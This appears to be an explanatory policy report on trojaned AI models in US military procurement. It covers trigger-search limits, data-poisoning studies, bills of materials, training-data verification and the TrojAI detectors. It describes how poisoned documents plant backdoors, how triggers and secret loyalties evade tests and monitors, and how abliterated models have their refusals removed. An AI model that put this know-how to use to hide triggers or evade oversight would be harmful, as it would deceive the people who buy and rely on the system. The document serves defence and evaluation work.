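Testers could stop sampling typical inputs and hunt for the trigger instead. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and might have a vocabulary of 100,000 of them. The number of possible three-token sequences is

100,000³ = 10^15

At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years. A million tests a second would cut the time to 32 years, but adding a fourth token to the trigger would then raise it to more than three million years.

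This estimate could be too high or too low. Testers would find the trojan sooner if near misses also set it off. But they might have to try each phrase in several contexts, and they would have to recognise the bad output, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it recommends the second-best route for a convoy. A list of sequences would also miss a trigger like the one in Lamerton and Roger's models, which was a kind of user, not a phrase. Smarter searches can be more efficient than trying every sequence, but cryptographers have proved that some trojans cannot be found by any practical search with only black-box access.

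The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached the same conclusion in a study for the Air Force. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) states that "it is intractable to test against all possible triggers". It recommends making trojan attacks harder to carry out, largely by controlling access to data and models. It also recommends monitors that track a model in use and intervene if its performance drops, with testers simulating a trojan attack to see whether the monitor detects it. The study proposes these monitors for attacks meant to degrade overall performance. A monitor would have much less to detect if a model misidentified one vehicle and got everything else right.

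The Defense Department's guidebook has a stronger version of this idea, in which a simpler, more dependable model takes over whenever the main one seems unreliable. One way to decide when to switch is to check whether the current input resembles the training data. But a data-poisoning attack puts the trigger in the training data, so a triggered input might resemble that data too.

The guidebook, like the National Academies, states plainly that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components". The department's main reasons are that models are opaque, have huge numbers of parameters, depend on their training data in complicated ways and can react sharply to small changes in input. These reasons would apply even if every supplier were honest and competent. The guidebook also quotes the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, which thought that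 ensuring a proper response to every possible input "will exceed the capability of conventional testing". The board wanted testers to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then check a selection in the real world. That would help with conditions too dangerous to stage, but the simulation would not include a trigger, such as a sticker, that nobody had modelled.

Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that a network will never produce a given dangerous output for any input within a certain range, including inputs that nobody has tested. The guidebook's example is a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Evaluators would also need the network itself to construct such a proof, which is an argument for giving them white-box access.

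### What behavioural testing can catch

Ordinary tests stop careless attackers. A buyer who required 85 percent accuracy on speed-limit signs would have rejected Gu and colleagues' bomb-sticker network without knowing anything about trojans. The National Academies committee expected existing Air Force tests to reveal attacks that push performance below the required level. Crude data poisoning often lowers performance that far. Strict thresholds for each type of object, not just for the average, therefore force an attacker to be more careful.

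The 32,000-year figure also assumes a blind search, which is not how red teams work. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately, with red teams testing the worst case. In the methods it describes, each result determines the next test. This works well when part of a trigger produces part of the reaction, such as a drop in the model's confidence. If only the whole trigger has any effect, early results are no help and the search is little better than guessing. A red team can still narrow the search by considering what a particular enemy would want the model to do, and when.

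A trigger is also useless unless the attacker can deliver it in the field. This helps testers most when the model takes its input from a narrow sensor, as when it identifies vehicles in drone video. The attacker has to put the trigger on a real object, and the camera has to pick it up from various distances and angles and in changing light. A nine-pixel colour patch can take about 10^65 different values, but differences of a few pixel values would be lost under these conditions. Testers can therefore concentrate on markings, panels and odd camouflage, and on the few errors that would matter most, such as taking a tank for a truck. They know the right answer for every picture, so they can recognise a failure immediately. They have a reasonable chance of finding the trigger, though they could still miss it, since something as ordinary as a yellow Post-it note can serve as one.

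Testers have much less chance of finding a trigger in a general language model. An attacker can put a phrase into any document, email or web page that the model may read, and copying doesn't degrade text the way distance blurs a sticker. If the trigger is a situation that will arise anyway, nobody has to deliver it. Testers often have no single correct output to compare with the model's answer. They also cannot work from a fixed list of tasks, because people use these models for tasks the developers never trained them to do. The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, black-box audits failed to detect narrow secret loyalties.

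The National Academies committee found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with the usual protections, so not every laboratory attack should be treated as a military threat. That finding offers less reassurance about a trojan that was already in the model when the Air Force bought it. The committee also warned that tampering with open-source training data can be difficult to detect and can compromise a system once it is in use.

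### Whether the Pentagon can test enough

Selective searching takes skilled people and time, and critics doubt that the Pentagon has enough of either. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff before the order, which limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a larger loss of nearly 100 civilian posts, possibly because it includes vacancies.

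The cuts matter for AI because a Pentagon directive makes this office responsible for evaluating whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have been tested rigorously in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active projects on a fast-track route for new weapons (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by then (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s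 ambitions*).

The department argues that slow testing also does harm because troops have to wait for equipment they need. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth blamed "redundant" functions not required by law for slowing the delivery of the best systems. He said the change would mean "that warfighters get what they need faster", DefenseScoop reported, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO agreed that some processes had become more streamlined. Officials make the same argument about AI. The Pentagon's AI office became part of its research and engineering branch in 2025, and Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, saw the wider consolidation as "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*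 (2026).

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, thinks the department is moving too fast. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the 2025 contracts with four frontier AI companies allow. She said that halving the test office "speaks for itself". She also thought the companies' commercial models would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical military work.

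Khlaaf's example was Grok, the xAI model, which praised Adolf Hitler after the company changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The model's behaviour changed without retraining, so a test completed the week before would have covered a different system. The guidebook similarly warns that retraining can change a model's performance by an unpredictable amount.

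She also said that an independent assessment "guarantees that no aspect of the system's pipeline is compromised". That is too strong if the assessors can only run the model and look at its outputs. A fully staffed test office would catch more honest mistakes and crude attacks, and could give red teams more time, but it would still have 10^15 three-token phrases to try. Hegseth's complaint about redundancy hardly applies to red-teaming for trojans, because there was little to duplicate. The Army's own researchers said in 2024 that the ability to assess every kind of AI system did not yet exist at scale.

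## What records of data and components can reveal

Evaluators who cannot find a trigger by testing a model could instead check where it came from. NIST's taxonomy rates poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Records are more useful when an attack requires more control. Replacing a tenth of a dataset would probably leave signs in any decent record, but altering a few hundred web pages might not.

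### How little poison is enough

Earlier studies of poisoned language models mostly assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models are trained on more text, so they should be harder to poison under that assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models.

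The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work. But 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

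or 0.00016 percent. If the clean documents were about as long, that is one document in 620,000.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The trojan made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

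Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. The only other behaviour the researchers planted during pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) was a switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They did not check whether such trojans survive post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

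Zhang (2026) has since answered part of this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Zhang pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command on about 92 percent of inputs with the trigger. Poisoning 0.0005 percent still had some effect. A damaging trojan can therefore survive clean post-training, at least in small models. But Zhang measured the poison as a share of the data, so the results do not show whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for this behaviour too.

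An attacker can also compromise a model later, when another developer adapts it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses such attacks on coding agents, which write and run software. A poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

These results strengthen the premise that a bought-in model may carry a planted fault, because the fault can be there even if the supplier did nothing wrong. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-weight models. Nobody knows how many attackers have tried. But to rule out poisoning, a record would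 sometimes have to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents among more than a hundred million.

### A bill of materials, field by field

Early in 2024, shortly before it turned to the summary card, the Army asked companies to comment on a bill of materials with three parts. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, from a security company that replied, lists them:

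- the software used to build and validate the model
- the model's architecture, training data, settings and intended use
- the "lineage and pedigree" of the data.

Bynum's amendment of 2026 divides the same material into dozens of fields and adds hardware.

**Model lineage**, the record of which earlier models a developer started from, would expose an untrusted base model. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Abliteration itself changes the weights, so a difference from the original model would not show that someone had also inserted a trojan. With a lineage field, the Army could reject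 any system built on such a model. The field would not help if the trojan was in a base model from a respectable company, and every model built on that one could inherit the trojan.

**Dataset origin and processing history**, in Bynum's version, would include each dataset's supplier, creator and country of origin. The Army could then spot a dataset that researchers already know to be bad, or one from a source it distrusts. These records would not reveal a few altered pages in a web crawl, which is a mass copy of public web pages. The entry could give the crawl's name, date and origin correctly even if the crawl contained the 250 poisoned pages.

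The amendment also calls for identifying the data sources a model uses while it is running. This information is useful against prompt injection, which does not change the training data or weights. If an enemy had planted instructions in a document store, investigators could look up which systems had been reading from it.

**Hashes** are short strings that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. The amendment requires an "integrity reference" for every model and dataset. It does not define the term, but the reference could be a hash. The Army could then calculate the hash of the file it received and compare it with the supplier's value. If the two match, the Army can be confident that nobody swapped or altered the file on the way, provided the supplier's value arrived by a route an attacker did not control.

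But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the supplier recorded. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could plant a trojan by editing a very small part of a finished model. The Army would see a mismatch if the edit came after the supplier recorded the hash, but a file edited before then would pass. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could detect such edits, but they have to examine the weights to do it.

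**Software dependencies** include the programs used for training, third-party packages, and the packages those rely on. Bynum's text also names extensions to code editors. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) is about one such extension, which borrowed the name of Anthropic's coding tool. ("Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer.) An attacker who got into a developer's machine this way might alter training data or weights. The dependency list would show which suppliers had used an extension known to be malicious, but it would not reveal a malicious extension that nobody had yet identified, or what the attacker did once inside.

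**Hardware** was missing from the Army's concept. Brown, Travers and Khlaaf recommended adding it in *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, the company's full reply to the Army office behind Linchpin. They reasoned that the processors that run AI models can have their own weaknesses, such as leaking data. Bynum's version of the hardware entry would cover processors, storage, networks and cloud regions. The Army could use the entry to find systems running on a chip with a known flaw, but it would not describe what the model had learned.

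### The gaps that Trail of Bits found

Brown and colleagues supported the bill of materials as a natural extension of existing practice. But they warned the Army not to treat a model as just another software component, and they did not think a bill of materials could provide a complete security audit. Some important facts about training and use do not fit in a static list, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples, which an attacker might exploit. Brown and colleagues also thought the Army's concept failed to address other dangers, including poisoned web-scale datasets and trojaned language models.

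Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision, creates another gap. Engineers use it to make a model run faster or on smaller hardware, such as the computer on a drone. Brown and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the conversion to introduce a trojan. The compressed file also has a different hash from the original. A record or security inspection of only the original therefore does not describe the compressed file. Bynum's amendment partly closes this gap because it calls for every model version deployed in production.

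The Army's concept also did not cover models that a contractor can reach only through an outside company's interface. Suppose a contractor builds a tool that summarises intelligence reports by sending them to a commercial language model. The contractor never holds the weights and probably does not know what data the model was trained on. It can fill in the model's name and supplier, but only the outside company can fill in the datasets. Brown and colleagues add that a bill of materials cannot link a particular output to a particular model. If the outside company changed the model without announcing it, the contractor's paperwork would be out of date and the contractor might not know.

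Bynum's amendment covers outside interfaces, but it has no exception for contractors who cannot get the details of the model behind them. Read literally, it would make many contracts depend on the large model companies' cooperation. Trail of Bits wanted those companies to adopt open-source principles, which would solve the problem, but the companies have commercial reasons not to.

Brown and colleagues thought compiling a complete bill by hand would be prohibitively expensive for all but trivial systems, because usually no single organisation has all the knowledge needed. They estimated that automated tools would cost $2 million to $4 million to develop, and that a database of AI weaknesses would cost about the same. Trail of Bits builds tools of this kind for ordinary software, so it knew the costs but also had some commercial interest in the work. These are still small sums for a defence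 department. The technical problem was harder. Early in 2024, Trail of Bits thought practical tools for automatically tracing the history of data were "still years away".

### Whether inspecting the data would be enough

An evaluator could ask for the training data as well as a description of it. A person reading 300 words a minute without sleep would need more than a thousand years to get through 260 billion tokens, so software has to do most of the screening.

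Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand (both rates are invented). In the largest training set in the Souly experiments, it would catch 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and flag about 155,000 clean ones. A developer who screens before training can discard everything flagged, which removes about 0.1 percent of the text and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a trojan. An imperfect filter can therefore defeat this attack, unless the attacker supplies many more documents or ones the filter is worse at recognising.

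A buyer who screens the same data after training is in a weaker position. The model has already learned from all 250 documents, and somebody has to pick out the 225 real cases from 155,000 false alarms. This search is easier for auditors who already suspect a particular behaviour. One convincing case might be reason enough to reject the model, but if reviewers find nothing, the 25 documents that the filter missed are still in the data, and so is anything it was not designed to catch.

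*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a deliberately one-sided test that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a trojan when mixed with clean data, so approving datasets one at a time is not enough.

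### Checking a stated history against the weights

All these uses depend on the record being true. A dishonest supplier could train a model on one dataset and list another. Brown and colleagues recommend digital signatures on data, models and the software used to build them. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since. Signing takes little effort and makes it difficult to rewrite a record later, but a supplier can still sign a false record.

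In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a procedure called proof-of-training-data, which checks whether the listed data really produced the weights and takes less computing than repeating the whole training run. The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the auditor checks whether these are consistent with one another. The paper rejects repeating the whole run as far too expensive, since a government that did it routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited. The results also would not match exactly, because small variations in hardware make every run slightly different.

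One check is to repeat a small part of the training. The auditor starts from a checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data that the developer lists next, and compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the developer's own next checkpoint, Wᵢ. The segment passes if

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)] < ε

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. In words, the auditor's result and the developer's must be close together compared with how far the training moved the weights. The tolerance ε allows for the variations in hardware. Retraining is expensive, so the auditor does it only for a few segments, chosen at random or because they look suspicious.

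A cheaper check relies on memorisation. A model predicts text that it has just learned from slightly better than similar text that it has never seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If there is no jump for many of the listed documents, the developer probably skipped them or made up the checkpoint. The auditor can do this with about 1 percent of the data.

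Choi and colleagues also want to stop a developer from inventing an innocent training record after training. Under their rules, a hash of the dataset determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Changing one example would change the entire order, so it should be extremely difficult to find a different dataset that fits the finished weights. This also addresses much of Trail of Bits' concern about data order, because the developer no longer chooses the order.

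The new checks used about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. The researchers tried them mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The checks caught training histories spliced together from two runs, and made-up checkpoints meant to disguise the join. In another experiment, the researchers secretly added 5 percent extra data, taken from computer code, to one of the run's 18 segments. The memorisation check missed this because an auditor cannot test for documents that nobody has listed. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining that segment confirmed that something was wrong.

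Five percent of one segment is about 0.28 percent of the whole run, more than 1,700 times the share of poisoned text that was enough in the 13-billion-weight models. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data, so it cannot yet detect inserted trojans. It also misses small changes made directly to the weights. They present it as an opening proposal, with no proof that it would stop a clever developer from cheating.

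The procedure also requires the auditor to have hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run, which may be impossible if the developer uses specialised equipment. It does not work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data do not exist in advance. Many developers use reinforcement learning in post-training, so the last stages of a model's training could remain unverified even if the supplier cooperated fully.

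The supplier would also have to reveal its data, weights and code, which is more than the Army asked for in 2023, when companies refused. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to avoid this. The developer gives the auditor only hashes of the training data and checkpoints, and sends the files to a computing cluster that both sides have agreed to trust. The cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. It confirms that the files match the hashes and runs the checks, so the auditor can learn the result without seeing the files.

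Even a perfect version of this procedure would show only that the listed data produced the weights, not that the data were clean. It is more useful for ensuring that the Army can rely on the list when it later needs to consult it.

### Tracing affected systems after a compromise

*Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 18 November 2026) reported that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained code that stole login credentials for cloud services. The Defense Department could use the lists that Bynum proposed to look up which systems contained either version. Those lists would include indirect dependencies, which is important because a contractor's system may contain a package only because another package needs it.

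Searches like this work for ordinary software partly because the lists can be checked against a public catalogue of known flaws. Brown and colleagues found no adequate equivalent for datasets, training settings and other parts specific to AI. The existing databases were mostly collections of incidents and had no strict definition of a vulnerability.

The remedy also differs, because a supplier can replace a malicious package with a corrected version, but deleting a poisoned dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. The Army would have to withdraw the model, have the supplier retrain it from a checkpoint saved before it was trained on the dataset, or inspect it closely for a trojan.

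Tracing makes such an inspection much more informative. Take the invented inspection that catches 80 percent of trojans and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of clean models. If one model in a hundred has a trojan, only about 7 percent of its alarms are correct, and the Army would mostly be rejecting good models. But suppose that 30 percent of the models trained on a particular poisoned dataset have a trojan. If the Army inspects only those models, the share of alarms that are correct rises to

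(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

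## How a model's weights are searched for a trojan

To inspect a suspect model in this way, the Army would need a method for finding a trojan in a finished set of weights. The largest public effort to develop one is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA announced it in February 2019, research teams from universities and companies began work in 2020, and the final report came out in January 2026.

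In September 2019 Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, listed trojans among the three main kinds of attack on AI, along with adversarial examples and attacks that recover a model's training data. He said that many common techniques had been built without "intelligent adversaries in mind" and that less than one percent of AI research dealt with such threats (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

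### How the programme tested detectors

IARPA designed TrojAI for a buyer who has the finished weights but cannot see the training data, and ran the programme as a series of contests. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them. The models ranged in size from simple malware detectors, through image classifiers, object detectors and game-playing agents, to language models.

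In each round, NIST released some of the models, labelled clean or trojaned, so that the teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest on its own machines. Each team sent NIST its detector in a container, a single file holding a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container without an internet connection on the hidden models and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter.

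The teams could not solve cases by hand because the models were hidden from them. Reese and colleagues explain that IARPA wanted automated tools, so having people study a model's inputs and outputs for clues was outside the programme's scope. An Army evaluator would be free to do this in addition to running the software. TrojAI's scores therefore measure what software can do unaided, which may be less than a good investigator could do with it.

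NIST eventually adopted ROC-AUC as its main measure of detector performance. A detector gives every model a suspicion score, and ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. NIST had begun with a measure that heavily penalised confident mistakes, but the teams then spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. ROC-AUC removed the incentive to do this. It does not establish how high a suspicion score should be before a buyer rejects a model.

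### Looking for odd statistics

The teams settled on two main approaches. One of them, weight analysis, does not run the suspect model at all. It usually works like this:

1. The analyst collects many models of the same type, some known to be clean and some known to have trojans.
2. Software calculates statistics from each model's weights, such as the largest and smallest values, the average and the spread, for each layer or part of a layer.
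3. A simple classifier learns which combinations of these statistics distinguish the trojaned models from the clean ones.
4. The software calculates the same statistics for the suspect model, and the classifier gives it a score.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, explained why a trojan might leave a statistical mark. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each category. Suppose a trojan sends every picture with the trigger to the category "speed limit". The row for "speed limit" then has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, so it collects an unusual number of positive weights. The team added up the weights in each row k,

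sₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ

and tested whether one total stood well apart from the others. This reasoning applies only to a trojan that works on any picture. If the trigger affects only stop signs, the row has less extra work to do.

Weights are hard to compare between models because the neurons in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does. The weight in a given position may therefore serve different functions in two models. One team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. On image classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the ROC-AUC for trojan detection from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. Sorting made detection worse for models adapted from a shared original, whose neurons were already in matching positions.

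For adapted models, the analyst can subtract the weights of the original, which serves as a reference model (one known or believed to be clean). This leaves only the changes made since then, so it does not help find a trojan that was already in the original. Subtraction made detection so much easier that NIST trained models from scratch whenever it could, to keep the contest difficult. The Army may often be able to use this method, because a supplier may have adapted a well-known open model, which the lineage field in a bill of materials would identify.

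Weight analysis is quick. One team's software checked a whole round of PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. But researchers found that detection gets worse as models grow, when the dataset and trigger stay the same.

A simple calculation shows one reason. Suppose that planting a trojan moves the weights by a fixed total distance D, and that the change spreads evenly over N weights. Each weight then moves by

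D / √N

In a model with seven billion weights, each change would be more than 800 times smaller than in a model with 10,000. Real trojans aren't spread this evenly, but Reese and colleagues give much the same explanation: many slight changes can add up to a strong effect in a large model, while a small model needs larger and more visible ones. A larger model also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. Those examples are expensive to produce when each is a language model.

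How easily a trojan can be found depends on the network's task as well as its size. A network that needs all its capacity for a difficult job has little to spare for a trojan, so adding one tends to disturb something noticeable. A very large network doing a simple job, such as a general language model that a contractor uses only to sort messages, has plenty of spare weights that could hold a trojan.

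### Working backwards to the trigger

The other main approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the smallest change that forces the model to give a particular answer.

Neural Cleanse, an early version for images, uses a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern p, which goes in their place. For each possible target category t it looks for

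min over m, p of Σᵢ L(F_Θ((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

where the xᵢ are clean pictures, F_Θ is the suspect model, and L measures how far its answer is from t. The sum is small when the altered pictures all end up in category t. The last term, ‖m‖₁, adds up the values in the mask and so measures roughly how much of the picture has changed, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes the same two aims, forcing the wrong answer and keeping the mask small.

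The software repeats the search for every category and compares the results. Changing a clean model's answer from "stop" to "speed limit" on many different pictures should take a large alteration. If a patch the size of a Post-it note is enough, the model probably has a trojan.

The search relies on gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. Calculating them requires the weights. Gradients can also reveal a small tendency towards the target category before the model's final answer changes, but a red team that sees only final answers would miss it.

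Trigger inversion takes much more computation than weight analysis. Object detectors are particularly slow to search because they consider many regions of each picture, and a trigger might affect any of them. In one TrojAI round, existing methods needed an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed ODSCAN, which finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising regions and pairs of categories.

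Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially for the larger models of the later rounds. The results for individual rounds are more mixed. These are the best ROC-AUC figures they report for each approach:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
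| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | none reported | 1.00 |

Both approaches did poorly on the network-traffic models, which were far smaller than a language model, so size is not the only difficulty. The February 2023 round used more varied datasets and model designs than the August 2022 round, which reduced the performance of weight analysis the most.

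Trigger inversion also gives the buyer a reconstructed patch, which an evaluator can test on new pictures. The evaluator could then show the result to the supplier. Because weight analysis produces only a score, one TrojAI team suggested using it to screen models quickly and using trigger inversion to investigate the suspicious ones.

### From pictures to words

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between "tank" and "truck". *LMSanitator* (2023) explains that gradients therefore can't be applied directly to text. The Purdue and Massachusetts team got around this with PICCOLO, which replaces an unknown trigger word with a blend of the whole vocabulary,

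Σᵥ wᵥeᵥ, with every wᵥ ≥ 0 and Σᵥ wᵥ = 1

where eᵥ is the list of numbers that represents word v inside the model. The weights wᵥ in the blend can change smoothly, so the search can use gradients. At the end, the words with the largest wᵥ are the likeliest parts of the trigger.

PICCOLO can detect a trojan without recovering the exact trigger phrase. It takes the words likely to be in the trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, since training has made a trojaned model especially sensitive to its trigger. Its developers tested it on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them with trojans, and report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. It came first in two of TrojAI's text rounds in 2021.

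Papers on other detectors report weaknesses in PICCOLO. Its developers had included trojans with "dynamic" triggers in their tests, such as a sentence structure or a writing style instead of a fixed phrase. *CLIBE* (2024) argues that PICCOLO's success against the dynamic trigger it examined depended heavily on which clean sentences the tester used in the search, and that some style triggers leave no recurring phrase to find. *LMSanitator* reports that PICCOLO hardly worked on trojans planted in a base model before the model was adapted to a task. The Army plans to adapt base models in this way.

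*CSO-LLM* (2026) tried PICCOLO on newer language models, including two from the Qwen3 family. PICCOLO never scored more than 6 out of 30 in a series of tests of how well it recovered the trigger. It can still flag a model without recovering the trigger, but an evaluator would then have less evidence to show a supplier.

General language models are harder to search than classifiers, which have a limited number of categories that the software can try one by one as the target. A language model can produce any text, so the evaluator knows neither the trigger nor the response. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that a search for both at once swings back and forth without settling on an answer.

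BAIT, from the same team as PICCOLO, searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. An evaluator who supplies the first word may therefore get the rest without the trigger.

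Suppose the hidden response is "Click here for more information", with a harmful link. The evaluator takes unrelated questions, about cooking, tax and football perhaps, and starts each answer with "Click". A clean model would continue in different ways, but a trojaned model would tend to complete the same sentence every time. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token, y₁. At each later step s it finds the token v with the highest average probability over n ordinary prompts:

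qₛ = max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ P(v | promptᵢ, y₁ … yₛ₋₁)

If qₛ stays high step after step, the model is producing a fixed output regardless of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the search has 100,000 starting points, one per token, compared with 10^15 possible three-token triggers.

BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five older search methods they adapted for the task averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same averages but counts 153 models and six types of attack, so the test set seems to have grown. BAIT also scored 1.00 in both versions of TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round and needed no adjustment for the second.

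BAIT, the most successful detector in the language-model round, needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, and its developers also ran it on three closed models from OpenAI. This weakens the case for demanding weights, at least for trojans with a fixed response.

BAIT's main limitation is that it relies on the trojan producing a fixed response. If a trojan made a model recommend slightly worse routes, the words would differ each time, and BAIT would have no sentence to complete. The same would be true of the secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models.

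### Perfect scores and less reliable trojans

Four teams scored a perfect 1.0 in the April 2024 round. One of them, from the research institute SRI, generated text from each model and looked for sequences whose parts predicted each other unusually well, a sign that the model had memorised them.

The round had only 12 test models, however. If six of them had trojans, a perfect ranking means that some threshold would have caught all six. A detector with a true catch rate of c would catch six out of six with probability c⁶, and

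c⁶ = 0.05 gives c ≈ 0.61

So the result is compatible with a detector that catches little more than 60 percent of such trojans. Luck is very unlikely to explain the result, since only one of the 924 ways to choose six models out of 12 is right.

The test models were also an easy selection in one respect, because NIST accepted a trojaned language model only if each of its triggers produced the attacker's response more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers later ran the best detector from each of the four teams on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out, in which every trigger fell short of 95 percent. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing.

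An attacker might be content with an unreliable trojan. Suppose a marking makes a model miss a vehicle only 30 percent of the time. If ten vehicles carry it and the failures are independent, the chance that the model misses at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

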